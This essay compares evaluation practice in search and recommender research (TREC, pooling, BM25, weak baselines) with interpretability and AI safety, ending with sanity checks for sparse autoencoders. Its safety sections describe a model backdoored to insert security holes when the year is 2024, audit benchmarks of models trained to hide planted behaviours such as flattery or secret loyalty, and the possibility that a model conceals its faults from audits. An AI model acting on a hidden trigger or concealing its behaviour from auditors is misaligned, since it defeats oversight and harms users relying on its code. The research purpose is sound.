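# Which Evaluation Lessons from Search and Recommender Research Transfer to Interpretability and AI Safety

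## The two kinds of research and how each tests its methods

Information retrieval is the field of computer science that produced search engines. The closely related field of recommender systems develops software that picks films, songs or products for each user of an online service. Both fields constantly publish new methods, and search researchers have spent more than sixty years working out how to tell whether a new method beats an old one. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside AI models, and AI safety research tries to keep those models from causing harm. Researchers in these two fields also need to compare new methods with old ones, but they have much less experience doing so. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing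 open problems. They think researchers too often accept an interpretability method because its results look plausible.

In all of these fields, a *baseline* is the method or control that researchers compare a new method against. A *benchmark* is a shared task, with fixed data, scoring and procedure, used to compare methods.

### Test collections, from Cranfield to TREC

Search researchers usually compare methods on test collections. A test collection consists of documents, queries and relevance judgments, which are an assessor's labels for whether, or how well, a document answers a query. *Blind Men and Elephants* (Banks, Over and Zhang, 1999) reprints several queries with the assessor's instructions. One query is for reports of ferry sinkings that killed 100 or more people. A report that describes a sinking but doesn't give the number of deaths counts as not relevant.

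The idea comes from the Cranfield experiments, which Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, ran between 1958 and 1966. According to *On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008), people had until then argued about how to index a library mostly on philosophical grounds. Cleverdon tested four indexing schemes against each other. Experts in each scheme indexed the same papers and searched for them. Each question had been written from one of the papers, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. Faceted classification came last. Cleverdon's team then investigated the failures and changed how the scheme was laid out on index cards, and this change to an implementation detail moved the scheme from last place to first.

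Critics objected that finding one known paper is a poor test of a search. So for the second Cranfield experiment, Cleverdon had judges decide which documents were relevant to each query. This gave the test collection its modern form. The collection held 1,400 documents, few enough for people to look for every relevant one. In the 1970s the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones led the design of a much bigger "ideal" test collection, but British funders would not pay for it, and the plan went unused for over a decade.

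The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revived the idea in the early 1990s with the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Each year NIST and the organisers of each task send out documents and queries. Research groups run their own search systems on them and send back ranked lists, called runs. Assessors judge the results, and everyone meets in the autumn to compare scores. According to NIST's *TREC Lingo*, a guide for newcomers, nobody "wins" TREC, and participants may not use their results in advertising, though Robertson observes that doing well still brings considerable kudos. The 2025 meeting was the thirty-fourth (Soboroff and Awad, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference (TREC 2025)*, 2026). NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026) lists seven tasks for the following year, including answering questions about videos and checking whether language models can stand in for human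 assessors.

### Pooling and average precision

Assessors can't read half a million documents for every query, so TREC uses a method called pooling. Assessors judge only the documents that the submitted systems ranked near the top, and every document outside this pool counts as not relevant. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) gives the figures for TREC-8, a 1999 collection with about 525,000 documents and 50 queries, or some 26 million document-query pairs. The organisers took the top 100 documents from 71 of the 129 runs, and the assessors judged 86,830 pairs, about a third of one per cent of the total.

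A new kind of search system might find relevant documents that no older system ranked highly, and get no credit for them. Voorhees and her colleagues tested this on TREC-8, a collection from 1999. They ran five newer systems on it, three of them built on neural networks, and pooled the results with most of the 1999 runs that had never contributed to a pool. New assessors then judged 3,842 further documents and found only 158 relevant. The researchers ranked all 134 runs twice, once with the old judgments and once with the enlarged set. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order, and got a value above 0.99. This is strong evidence that the old TREC-8 judgments rank newer systems fairly, though TREC-8 had an unusually large judging budget and included several good runs in which people had steered the search by hand. Assessors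 also disagree about relevance, and Voorhees and her colleagues note that a change of assessor shifts the rankings more than the new documents did.

The score behind most of these rankings is *average precision*. Precision at a given rank is the share of documents down to that rank that are relevant. To get average precision, one takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counts zero for every relevant document that the system missed, and divides the sum by the total number of relevant documents. Suppose a query has three relevant documents, and a system puts one at rank 1, another at rank 3, and misses the third:

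(1/1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.56

The same example shows how pooling can lower a system's score. Suppose the document at rank 2 also answers the query but never entered the pool. With a correct label, there would be four relevant documents, three of them in the top three places, and the score would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. The system scores 0.19 lower because nobody judged that document. Researchers usually report the mean over all queries, so that one such missing label matters less.

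### Two old methods that serve as baselines

The standard baseline in search is BM25, a formula that Robertson and his colleagues developed for the early rounds of TREC. It ranks documents by the query words they contain. A rare word adds more to a document's score than a common one, and each repetition of a word adds to the score, but less than the one before. BM25 also corrects for length, since a long document contains more words of every kind. Anyone using the formula has to set two constants, which control how fast repetitions lose their effect and how strong the correction for length is.

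BM25 still outperforms some neural search models, though others beat it. In the TREC-8 test it scored a mean average precision of 0.25, and two of the three neural systems scored lower. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) compared it with four neural models on 18 datasets that the models had not been specially trained on. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, BM25 averaged 0.429, and the neural models' averages ranged from 0.424 to 0.477.

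Nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend to a user what similar users liked, are a comparable old standby in recommender research. *Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) illustrates the task with a small table of ratings, used to decide whether User 1 should see Item 4 or Item 5.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | ? | ? |
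| User 2 | | 4 | 3 | | 5 |
| User 3 | | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| User 4 | 4 | | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| User 5 | 3 | | 3 | 2 | |

A common measure of similarity between two users is the cosine, which is the sum of the products of their ratings for each item, divided by the product of the lengths of their two rows of ratings. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, and missing ratings count as zero. User 1's similarity to Users 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 0.61, 0.67, 0.58 and 0.66. The system predicts a rating by averaging the neighbours' ratings, weighted by similarity. The prediction is (0.61 × 5 + 0.58 × 3) / (0.61 + 0.58), or about 4.0, for Item 5 and about 1.6 for Item 4, so the system recommends Item 5.

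User 3 is User 1's closest neighbour by cosine similarity, even though their ratings of Item 2 are three points apart. A different similarity measure or number of neighbours would change the weights. Castells and Jannach recommend the method as a baseline because it is simple, takes little compute and is still competitive. But a researcher who does not tune these choices is comparing a new method with a poor version of the baseline, and many published improvements in both fields disappeared when someone later tuned the baselines.

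In offline evaluation, a researcher with a log of past ratings or purchases hides part of it, has the system predict the hidden part, and scores the predictions. Castells and Jannach distinguish offline from online evaluation by when the test data arise. Offline data exist before the system makes any recommendation, while online data come from users who have received the recommendations, usually in an A/B test, which assigns live users at random to two versions of a system. An offline log may also be biased by whatever recommender was running when the company collected it. Search researchers accept a similar loss of realism when they use test collections, but Voorhees (2002), in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, points to control over the conditions, greater power to detect differences, and lower cost than experiments with users.

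### What interpretability research produces

A neural network turns its input into output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are called *activations*. Researchers can read all of them but struggle to say what they mean.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. In follow-up work, some of the same researchers trained probes to detect from the activations whether this backdoor was active. Given one random case with the trigger and one without, such a probe gave the case with the trigger a higher score more than 99% of the time. However, the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, so they knew the correct answer for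 every case.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to represent a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large number, in the hope that each feature has a meaning. Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't require anyone to name a property in advance. Researchers have used SAEs to extract millions of features from large language models.

A *circuit* is a set of components inside a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. In one much-studied case, a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Researchers traced the answer, "Mary", to components that detect the repeated name and copy the other one. They test such a claim by switching components off or overwriting their activations and checking whether the answer changes.

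An auditing tool helps an investigator find out whether a model has an unwanted behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such tools. It contains 56 models, one for each combination of four training recipes and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Models with a known behaviour planted on purpose are called *model organisms*. An AI agent investigates each model with a given tool and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a language model checks whether any guess is right. The baseline is the same agent with only an ordinary chat window.

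AuditBench's *black-box tools* use only a model's inputs and outputs. With prefilling, for instance, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The *white-box tools* read or change the model's activations. One of them, the SAE tool, records activations on 50 general questions and lists the features that respond most strongly at each point in the text.

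### What safety research evaluates

Safety researchers evaluate models as well as methods. To measure a model's behaviour, they put it in many situations and count how often the behaviour appears. Sheshadri and colleagues used this approach to check that the behaviours they had trained into their models had taken hold. For each model, they generated 50 scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, had a language model rate every response from 0 to 10, and reported the share that scored at least 5. All 56 altered models had a higher share than the original model, which had none of this training.

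A *defence* is a measure meant to prevent a bad outcome. The makers of the model with the 2024 backdoor tested several standard defences on it. In separate experiments, they trained it further on examples of good behaviour, with human feedback, or on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour. None of these methods removed the backdoor, and Barez and colleagues report that training on the provoking inputs often made it harder to detect. A *monitor* checks a model while it is working and raises an alarm if it detects a problem. The probe for the same backdoor would be a monitor if it ran while people were using the model. Researchers would then have to measure its false alarms and test it on inputs unlike its training data.

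### When a lesson transfers

Evaluation lessons from search and recommender research, including those from TREC, worked because certain conditions held in those fields. They transfer to interpretability and AI safety only if the same conditions hold there.

Pooling shows why one has to check whether a method's conditions hold, since they can lapse even within search. Robertson says pooling needs a collection that is not too big and long lists from many different kinds of system, preferably including some with human searchers. TREC-8 met these conditions, but by 2008 there were fewer groups per task and collections were growing towards the size of the web. Robertson reported that pooling was by then under suspicion, although the procedure had barely changed.

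Suppose safety researchers pooled audits in the same way. Many teams would examine a model, judges would check each reported problem, and any problem that no team reported would count as absent. The judges could probably check the reports by trying to reproduce them, but the assumption that unreported problems are absent looks much weaker. The news articles in TREC-8 did not change to avoid retrieval, but a more capable model might conceal its faults, which is why Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to disclose the planted behaviours. A single miss could also matter more in an audit, because the missed behaviour may be the one that audits are meant to find, while a search system that misses one relevant document loses only a fraction of a point.

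A benchmark should also test an ability that the system needs. Test collections leave out most of what real searchers do, but Voorhees, following Spärck Jones, defends them in *On Test Collections for Adaptive Information Retrieval* as a test of search's core competency, because a system must be able to rank relevant documents even if that is not enough to serve its users. It is much less clear whether a safer model has to do well on any given interpretability benchmark. According to Barez and colleagues, the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

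## How weak baselines misled search and recommendation research

### Significant gains over a poor baseline

Suppose an old search method has a mean average precision of 0.30 on a test collection when an expert sets it up, but only 0.24 with careless settings. A research group adds a new idea to the careless version and reaches 0.27. A year later, another group adds a different idea to the careless version and reaches 0.28. Both groups have improved on their baseline by more than 10%, and both can publish a paper. But the old method with the expert's settings still gives better results than either new system.

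A test of statistical significance does not detect this problem. It compares two systems query by query and estimates how likely a difference this large would be if they were equally good. The increase from 0.24 to 0.27 can easily be significant, because the new system really is better than the careless version of the old one, and the test does not take into account what a careful version could have scored.

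The two new ideas together would not necessarily lift the expert's version from 0.30 to 0.37 either. Both might use the same signal, such as related words that the query leaves out, and the expert's version may already use it. Researchers can therefore publish significant gains every year without improving the field's best systems.

### Twenty years of scores in search research

Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues found this pattern in search in *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009). They collected scores from 108 papers published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Most of the scores were for ad hoc search, TREC's name for the basic task of ranking a fixed set of documents for a new query. On the older ad hoc collections, neither the baseline scores nor the scores of the proposed improvements rose over the decade. Only three papers reported a score above that of the best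 automatic system from the corresponding TREC meeting, even though the TREC participants lacked the later researchers' hindsight.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested Terrier, a free search system available to researchers since 2005. With BM25 and automatic query expansion, it scored 0.248 on the TREC-7 collection, and only four results published after its release were higher. This comparison addresses a possible objection that the best of many TREC systems was partly lucky and therefore an unfair target.

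Published scores did rise steadily on one web task, the topic distillation task of TREC 2003, in which systems had to find the main web pages on a broad topic. So the survey could detect progress where there was some. Bad habits also can't fully explain the flat scores elsewhere, since the conferences and their reviewers were the same. Perhaps a newer task left more room for easy improvements.

Nine years later, Jimmy Lin complained in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018) that little had changed. He compared the results of two recent papers on neural ranking models, which he did not name, with those of older methods on Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004 with 250 queries over news articles. The strongest of the older methods was BM25 combined with RM3, a form of query expansion. RM3 runs the query once, takes characteristic words from the top documents, adds them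 to the query with a chosen weight, and searches again. Lin tuned both parts by grid search, using different queries from those he used for scoring.

In the first paper, the best neural model had an average precision of 0.2971, against 0.2865 for the paper's own version of RM3. Lin's version of RM3 reached 0.2973. The researchers had built RM3 on their simplest baseline, and BM25 turned out to be a slightly better foundation. They had not been careless, since that baseline scored almost exactly the same as Lin's version of it. In the second paper, the best neural model scored 0.272, against 0.250 for the better of two BM25 baselines and 0.299 for BM25 with RM3.

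Lin acknowledged that two hand-picked papers prove only that such papers exist. He also had evidence that ad hoc search had not reached its ceiling, which would have been a more charitable explanation for the flat scores. When he used hindsight to pick the best settings for each query, the score for BM25 with RM3 rose from 0.302 to 0.440. A real system has no such hindsight, but much better rankings were clearly possible.

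Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, then reviewed the Robust04 literature more systematically in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). They found 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 with usable scores, and again no upward trend. In a third of the papers, the baseline scored below the median short-query system at the original TREC meeting. In nearly a quarter, even the proposed method scored below that median. Only six papers beat the best TREC system of 2004, and the highest score, 0.369, dated from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or new frameworks and never aimed for a record, but that hardly justifies such weak baselines in a third of all the papers.

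The same group also tested whether neural gains survive on top of a strong baseline. They took five neural models and gave each document a combined score:

α × (neural score) + (1 − α) × (score from BM25 with RM3)

They chose the weight α using separate queries. Of the five models, only DRMM brought a significant gain, from 0.303 to 0.315 in one setup and by a similar amount in the other. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the other four might have done better with more training data than TREC's judgments provide. Still, every paper that proposes a new ranking model should include this experiment, which did identify one real improvement.

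### The same pattern in recommender systems

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found 18 papers on deep-learning recommenders from four conferences between 2015 and 2018, but could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They reran those seven experiments with the original data and measures, and added simple methods such as nearest neighbours, trying 35 settings for each. Six of the seven neural methods did not consistently beat the simple ones.

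The word "consistently" matters because several of the six did win under some conditions. One was better only for lists of 100 or more recommendations, which few users would read. On data from the review site Epinions, however, the best method was a list of the most popular items, identical for every user. The hidden item was among its first five recommendations 54% of the time, against 42% for the neural method. The original paper did not include this baseline.

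The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the nearest-neighbour and graph-based methods by 10 to 20%. When the researchers tuned a linear model from 2011, Mult-VAE beat it by at most 5%, and on one common measure the lead almost disappeared. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) later extended the study to 26 papers and a wider range of older methods. They could rerun 12 of the neural methods, and only one was clearly better than the older methods, on only one dataset.

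Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, give a reason to doubt that weak baselines come from carelessness that better habits would cure. They studied MovieLens 10M, a public benchmark in which researchers predict a hidden tenth of ten million film ratings. The score is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better.

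Matrix factorization, an old method for this task, gives each user and each film a list of numbers. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the known ratings. Earlier papers had reported an error of 0.8197 for a Bayesian version of this method, among the worst on the benchmark. When Rendle and colleagues set up the Bayesian version carefully, they got an error of 0.7633, compared with 0.7634 for the best newer method.

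A lead of 0.0001 is a tie. But when they also added the date of each rating to the old method, an idea about ten years old, the error fell to 0.7587, well below any newer result. Their best model reached 0.7485, though that comparison slightly favors it because it also used information about which films each user had rated in the hidden part of the data, but not the ratings.

Most of the papers on MovieLens 10M had reported standard deviations, and the differences they found were statistically significant. One reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian method. Better settings improved the score that earlier papers had reported for that method by 0.056, or 140 times that standard deviation. The study by Rendle and colleagues shows that five years of significant results had not settled which method was better. It does not establish that the old method is best because, as they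 point out, the newer methods might also improve with more tuning.

### Weak baselines in 2025 and 2026

The problem has persisted even though these studies are well known. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined recommenders that try to infer what a user wants at the moment, such as comparing products or just browsing. They could run the code for 5 of 13 papers, or 38%, almost the same share as in 2019. For each of the five, at least one tuned older method consistently did better. Recommenders based on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, seem to have the same problem. According to *Eval4DiRec* (2026), a controlled study fully reproduced only a minority of their results, and well-tuned simpler methods often did better.

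The most instructive recent case involves search agents, which are language models that write a query, read the results, search again as needed, and then answer a question. The BrowseComp-Plus benchmark tests these agents with 830 questions and about 100,000 documents. In the benchmark's released results, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 58.3% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 73.0% with a neural search model, which looks like strong evidence for the neural model.

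In *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) built an agent that searches using only BM25. With GPT-5, it got 74.6% right. They had rescored the older results with the same judge, so the 16-point gap is not due to a difference in marking.

However, the researchers had changed several things at once. The older agent received the top five documents from each search. Pi-Serini keeps up to 1,000 results, shows the model short excerpts from the first five, and lets it browse further down the list or open a document. It also has a time limit of 300 seconds per question instead of a step limit, and it uses different constants in the BM25 formula. The researchers tested some of these changes separately, using a newer model, GPT-5.4.

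| Change | Model | Correct answers | Needed documents among the search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes together | GPT-5, all 830 questions | 58.3% → 74.6% | 61.7% → 90.5% |
| BM25 constants, default to tuned | GPT-5.4, 100 questions | 64.0% → 82.0% | 84.6% → 95.7% |
| Results kept per search, 5 to 1,000 | GPT-5.4 | not reported | 70.5% → 95.8% |
| Limit of 100 steps to limit of 300 seconds | GPT-5.4, 100 questions | 76.0% → 82.0% | 97.3% → 95.7% |

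The second row isolates the effect of tuning, because only two numbers changed. One is k₁, which controls how much repeated words count. In a document of average length, a word that occurs *t* times contributes in proportion to *t* / (*t* + k₁). With the default k₁ of 0.9, ten occurrences count about 1.7 times as much as one. With the tuned value of 25, they count about 7.4 times as much. The default suits short texts, but these documents average more than 5,000 words, and a single mention in a text that long may mean very little. The researchers also raised b, which controls the adjustment for document length, from 0.4 to its maximum of 1.

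So tuning alone raised accuracy by 18 points, but that doesn't show that tuning explains the whole 16-point gap in the first row. With 100 questions, the margin of error on that increase is about 12 points either way, treating the two runs as independent. The sample also seems to have been easier than the full set, on which the same tuned agent scored 73.3%. Hsu and colleagues also chose the constants using questions from the benchmark itself. This is probably a minor problem, since there are only two constants and a rather different value of k₁, 16, did about as well. Tuning probably accounts for a large part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

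Increasing the number of results kept from 5 to 1,000 put far more of the needed documents within the model's reach. But the share of those documents that the model saw, at least as excerpts, rose only from 70.5% to a peak of 74.7%. Without accuracy figures, one can't tell how much the extra results contributed to better answers.

We also can't conclude from the scores of 74.6% for BM25 and 73.0% for the neural search model that BM25 is better, because the neural model ran only in the old agent. A comparison that used to favour the neural model now favours BM25. Hsu and colleagues say that BM25 is not enough everywhere, and other recent work supports them. In *SAGE* (2026), BM25 consistently beat neural search models for research agents, but the documents were longer and the agents' queries were closer to lists of keywords. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, asked the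 same 500 questions over collections of increasing size. In the smallest, an agent that looked through the files directly scored 77.4 and BM25 scored 74.7, a difference within the margin of error. In the largest, with about 512,000 documents, BM25 scored 50.5 and the agent 30.7.

Even a published correction spreads slowly. *JevGPT* (October 2026), a paper about another research agent, includes Pi-Serini with its tuned constants among its baselines. Two other baselines share an agent and differ only in whether they search with BM25 or a neural model. The BM25 version uses the default constants of 0.9 and 0.4, which Hsu and colleagues had already shown to work badly on the same benchmark.

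### Why the baselines stayed weak

The most direct cause is unequal tuning. Researchers know their own method well and want it to win, and tuning the baseline makes their improvement look smaller. Lin suspects confirmation bias and explicitly does not allege dishonesty. More effort doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers working with MovieLens 10M generally did search for good settings. Rendle and colleagues suspect that such searches often cover too narrow a range. They may also leave out some choices entirely, such as how to initialise a model or when to stop training it. People who have used a method for years make these choices without thinking to mention them, so newcomers have no way of knowing about them.

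Copying then spreads a poor baseline from paper to paper. Shehzad and colleagues found that one team testing an intent-aware recommender took the "optimal" settings for three baselines from its own earlier paper, where it had apparently never tuned the embedding size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each user or item). Another team set the embedding size to 64 for every method "for a fair comparison". Different methods work best at different sizes, so this rule can handicap some of them.

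Researchers also copy baselines from one another. Several papers used a neural method called NCF as a state-of-the-art baseline, but when Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tested it on two datasets, simple methods beat it on one and a linear model beat it on the other. A later neural method could therefore improve on NCF and still perform worse than nearest-neighbour methods.

Such errors are hard to notice when every paper uses a different setup, because readers have no other results on the same data to show that a baseline's score is too low. The 108 papers in Armstrong and colleagues' survey used 83 different test collections, because researchers kept splitting and combining the original 11. In the 2019 recommender study, most datasets appeared in only one or two papers.

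Some experiments also had errors that tuning would not have fixed. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran one neural recommender on the training and test split its developers had shared, and it found 50% more of the hidden items than the best baseline. The paper had described this split as random, but it did not look random. On a new random split, the method did slightly worse than a list of the most popular items. In one of the intent-aware studies, test data had leaked into the training data for 17,290 of 23,566 users.

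Incentives help explain why these problems continued after 2009. According to Lin, a new method must more or less beat its baselines before a leading search conference will accept the paper. Researchers who hold themselves to a higher standard will publish less than their rivals, so nobody wants to go first. Lin proposed that conference organizers ban weak baselines outright. His argument is convincing, but the claim about reviewers rests mostly on the experience of the people making it, whereas unequal tuning and faulty data can be seen in the code.

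### Whether better baselines led to progress

These studies all exposed a lack of progress, but it is much less clear that fixing baselines leads to progress. In search, the 2009 warning seems to have changed little. Armstrong and his colleagues also built evaluatIR, a public database of results, but Lin reports that it was never widely adopted.

Progress did come soon after Lin's complaint, and he publicly recanted in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), written for the December 2019 issue of the same journal. The main reason was BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text and that researchers could adapt to ranking. BERT is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. In *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) credit the combination of transformers and pretraining with a "paradigm shift".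 BERT was built as a general language model, not because search researchers had started to tune BM25. The strong baselines probably made the change easier to recognise, since Lin already knew how well the old methods could perform at their best.

Recommender research has no comparable turning point. Its main conference has had a track for reproducibility papers since 2020. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) credit the track with improving transparency and documentation but see little effect on the diversity of methods.

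The best evidence that work on baselines can lead to progress comes from the Netflix Prize, which ended in 2009. Teams competed to predict film ratings that the organisers kept hidden, and many of them worked on plain matrix factorization. One of the better early versions, from 2007, had an error of 0.9094, and later teams reduced this to 0.8985 with the same basic method. That was a large gain by the contest's standards, since the best overall entry improved by about 0.01 between the progress prizes of 2007 and 2008. Once results for the basic method had settled, teams turned to richer models that used dates and viewing histories. A decade later, Rendle and colleagues found that these models worked best on MovieLens 10M.

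"On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines" attributes the difference between the Netflix Prize and MovieLens 10M to their incentives. Netflix Prize teams benefited from reducing error by any method, while researchers using MovieLens 10M needed a new method to publish. This explanation is plausible but rests on two cases. The Netflix contest also had a cash prize, hidden test data and many competitors, any of which might have mattered as much.

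Tuning a baseline can also be an improvement in itself, because users benefit from better answers even when the method isn't new. It can also show where further gains might come from. In the Pi-Serini experiment with GPT-5, the search results contained 90.5% of the needed documents, but the model saw at least an excerpt from only 62.7%. Hsu and colleagues conclude that further gains may depend more on helping the agent use what it has found than on improving the search method.

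### The lessons and what they depend on

1. Tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. This requires a score that can tell good settings from bad ones, which search gets from relevance judgments and recommender research from hidden ratings. It also requires separate data for tuning, and someone who knows the old method well.

2. Try the simplest method that could do the job, such as recommending the most popular items. Its output has to be of the same kind as the new method's, so that one score can cover both.

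3. Compare a new method with the best earlier result, whatever kind of method produced it. That result has to be public, and it has to come from the same data and the same scoring.

4. Add the new idea to the strongest existing system and check whether the gain survives. This only makes sense if the two can work together, as two ranking scores can in a weighted average.

5. Do not treat statistical significance as evidence that a baseline was set up well. This lesson depends on very little, and holds wherever a method's score varies with its settings.

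6. Keep the data, the division into training and test sets, and the scoring the same across papers. The test must go on representing the task, and researchers must not end up fitting their methods to it. The Netflix data held up well: after more than ten years, rankings on the public and private parts of the test data differed only slightly. But those were millions of old ratings, which could not change in response to a new recommender.

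7. Check again which baseline is strong when the task changes. BM25's standing varied with the length of the documents, the size of the collection and the style of the queries. To find this out, researchers had to run several candidates under the same conditions.

8. Give people credit for improving old methods. There has to be an agreed measure of improvement, and it should track what users care about. The Netflix Prize had the first of these, but a lower error on old ratings does not guarantee recommendations that people like better.

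## Random controls and simple rivals in interpretability

Interpretability researchers use the word "baseline" for three different comparisons. A *random control* replaces the learned part of a method with random values. A *simple rival* is an easy method that does the same job. The *best known method* is the one that has scored highest so far on the same task.

| Compared with | If the new method does no better | Counterpart in search or recommendation |
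|---|---|---|
| Random control | Its score is no evidence that it learned anything | Ranking the documents in random order |
| Simple rival | Its complexity brought no benefit on this task | Recommending the most popular items to everyone, or searching with BM25 |
| Best known method | It is not an advance on this task | The best system from the TREC meeting that produced the collection |

A new method can beat a random control and still lose to a simple rival. The neural search models that Lin complained about would surely have beaten a random order, but some of them lost to BM25 with query expansion. Search researchers seldom use a random control, because a random order of half a million documents has an average precision close to zero. Random controls score much higher on many interpretability metrics. Guessing may already score 0.5, and a method with random parts can do better, because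 it still works on the activations of a trained language model.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

An SAE has two halves. The encoder holds a list of weights for each feature and uses it to calculate how active that feature is, which for most features is zero. The decoder holds a direction for each feature, which is another list of numbers. It rebuilds the model's activations by adding up these directions, each multiplied by the activity of its feature:

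rebuilt activations = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant

Here z₁ is the first feature's activity and d₁ is its direction. Training normally adjusts both halves until the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of this training the usual scores require. They trained ordinary SAEs and three kinds of control on the same data with the same settings:

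- With a *frozen decoder*, every feature keeps a random direction, and training adjusts the encoder.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move a little. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine when a feature is active stay random. Training adjusts only the threshold for activity and the decoder.

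The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each SAE had 73,728 features and was trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers then applied four common tests. *Explained variance* measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. For the interpretability score, a language model read texts that strongly activated a feature and wrote a short description of the feature. A second copy of the model used that description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the feature. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5.

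*Sparse probing* tests whether a single feature matches a concept. Researchers pick the feature whose average activity differs most between, for example, positive and negative reviews, and train a classifier on that feature alone. *Causal editing* tests whether changing features changes only the target fact. For "Paris is in France", researchers replace some of the feature values for Paris with those for Tokyo. After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and for leaving other facts alone.

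On interpretability, the controls scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. The other results, for one widely used type of SAE, were as follows.

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

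Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls "match" trained SAEs, citing control scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did badly at probing. The researchers also repeated the training three times, across three model layers and two types of SAE, and tested the differences for significance. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing, and all 30 on explained variance. Training therefore helps, though often by only a few points.

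Some of the near-ties between trained SAEs and controls on causal editing mean very little. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it never changes the target fact and always leaves the other facts unchanged. At a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51. None of them could edit the model effectively there, so the test could not distinguish the trained SAEs from the controls.

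### How random the controls are

A more serious objection is that the controls still learn a great deal, because freezing the decoder leaves the encoder's roughly 170 million weights trainable.

The soft-frozen decoder can still change substantially during training. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and also reach a cosine of 0.6 with some useful direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can give a feature a cosine with a useful direction that is nearly thirty times the typical chance value. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any particular true feature, but a cosine of 0.6 may be enough for a good edit.

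Their own results support this. The causal-editing score was 0.55 with a frozen decoder, 0.68 when the directions could move as far as a cosine of 0.95, and 0.73 at 0.8. A small amount of learning in the decoder seems to account for most of the editing score, so some learning still seems necessary.

Sparse probing also involves learning outside the SAE, because the researchers use labelled examples to choose the best of 73,728 features. With so many to choose from, some will match a concept by luck, as Korznikov and colleagues themselves point out.

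The study establishes that an SAE can score high when either its feature directions or its patterns of activity are random. It doesn't establish that an SAE without any learning would score well. The high scores are still a problem for anyone who uses them to argue that individual features are real parts of the model's computation. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

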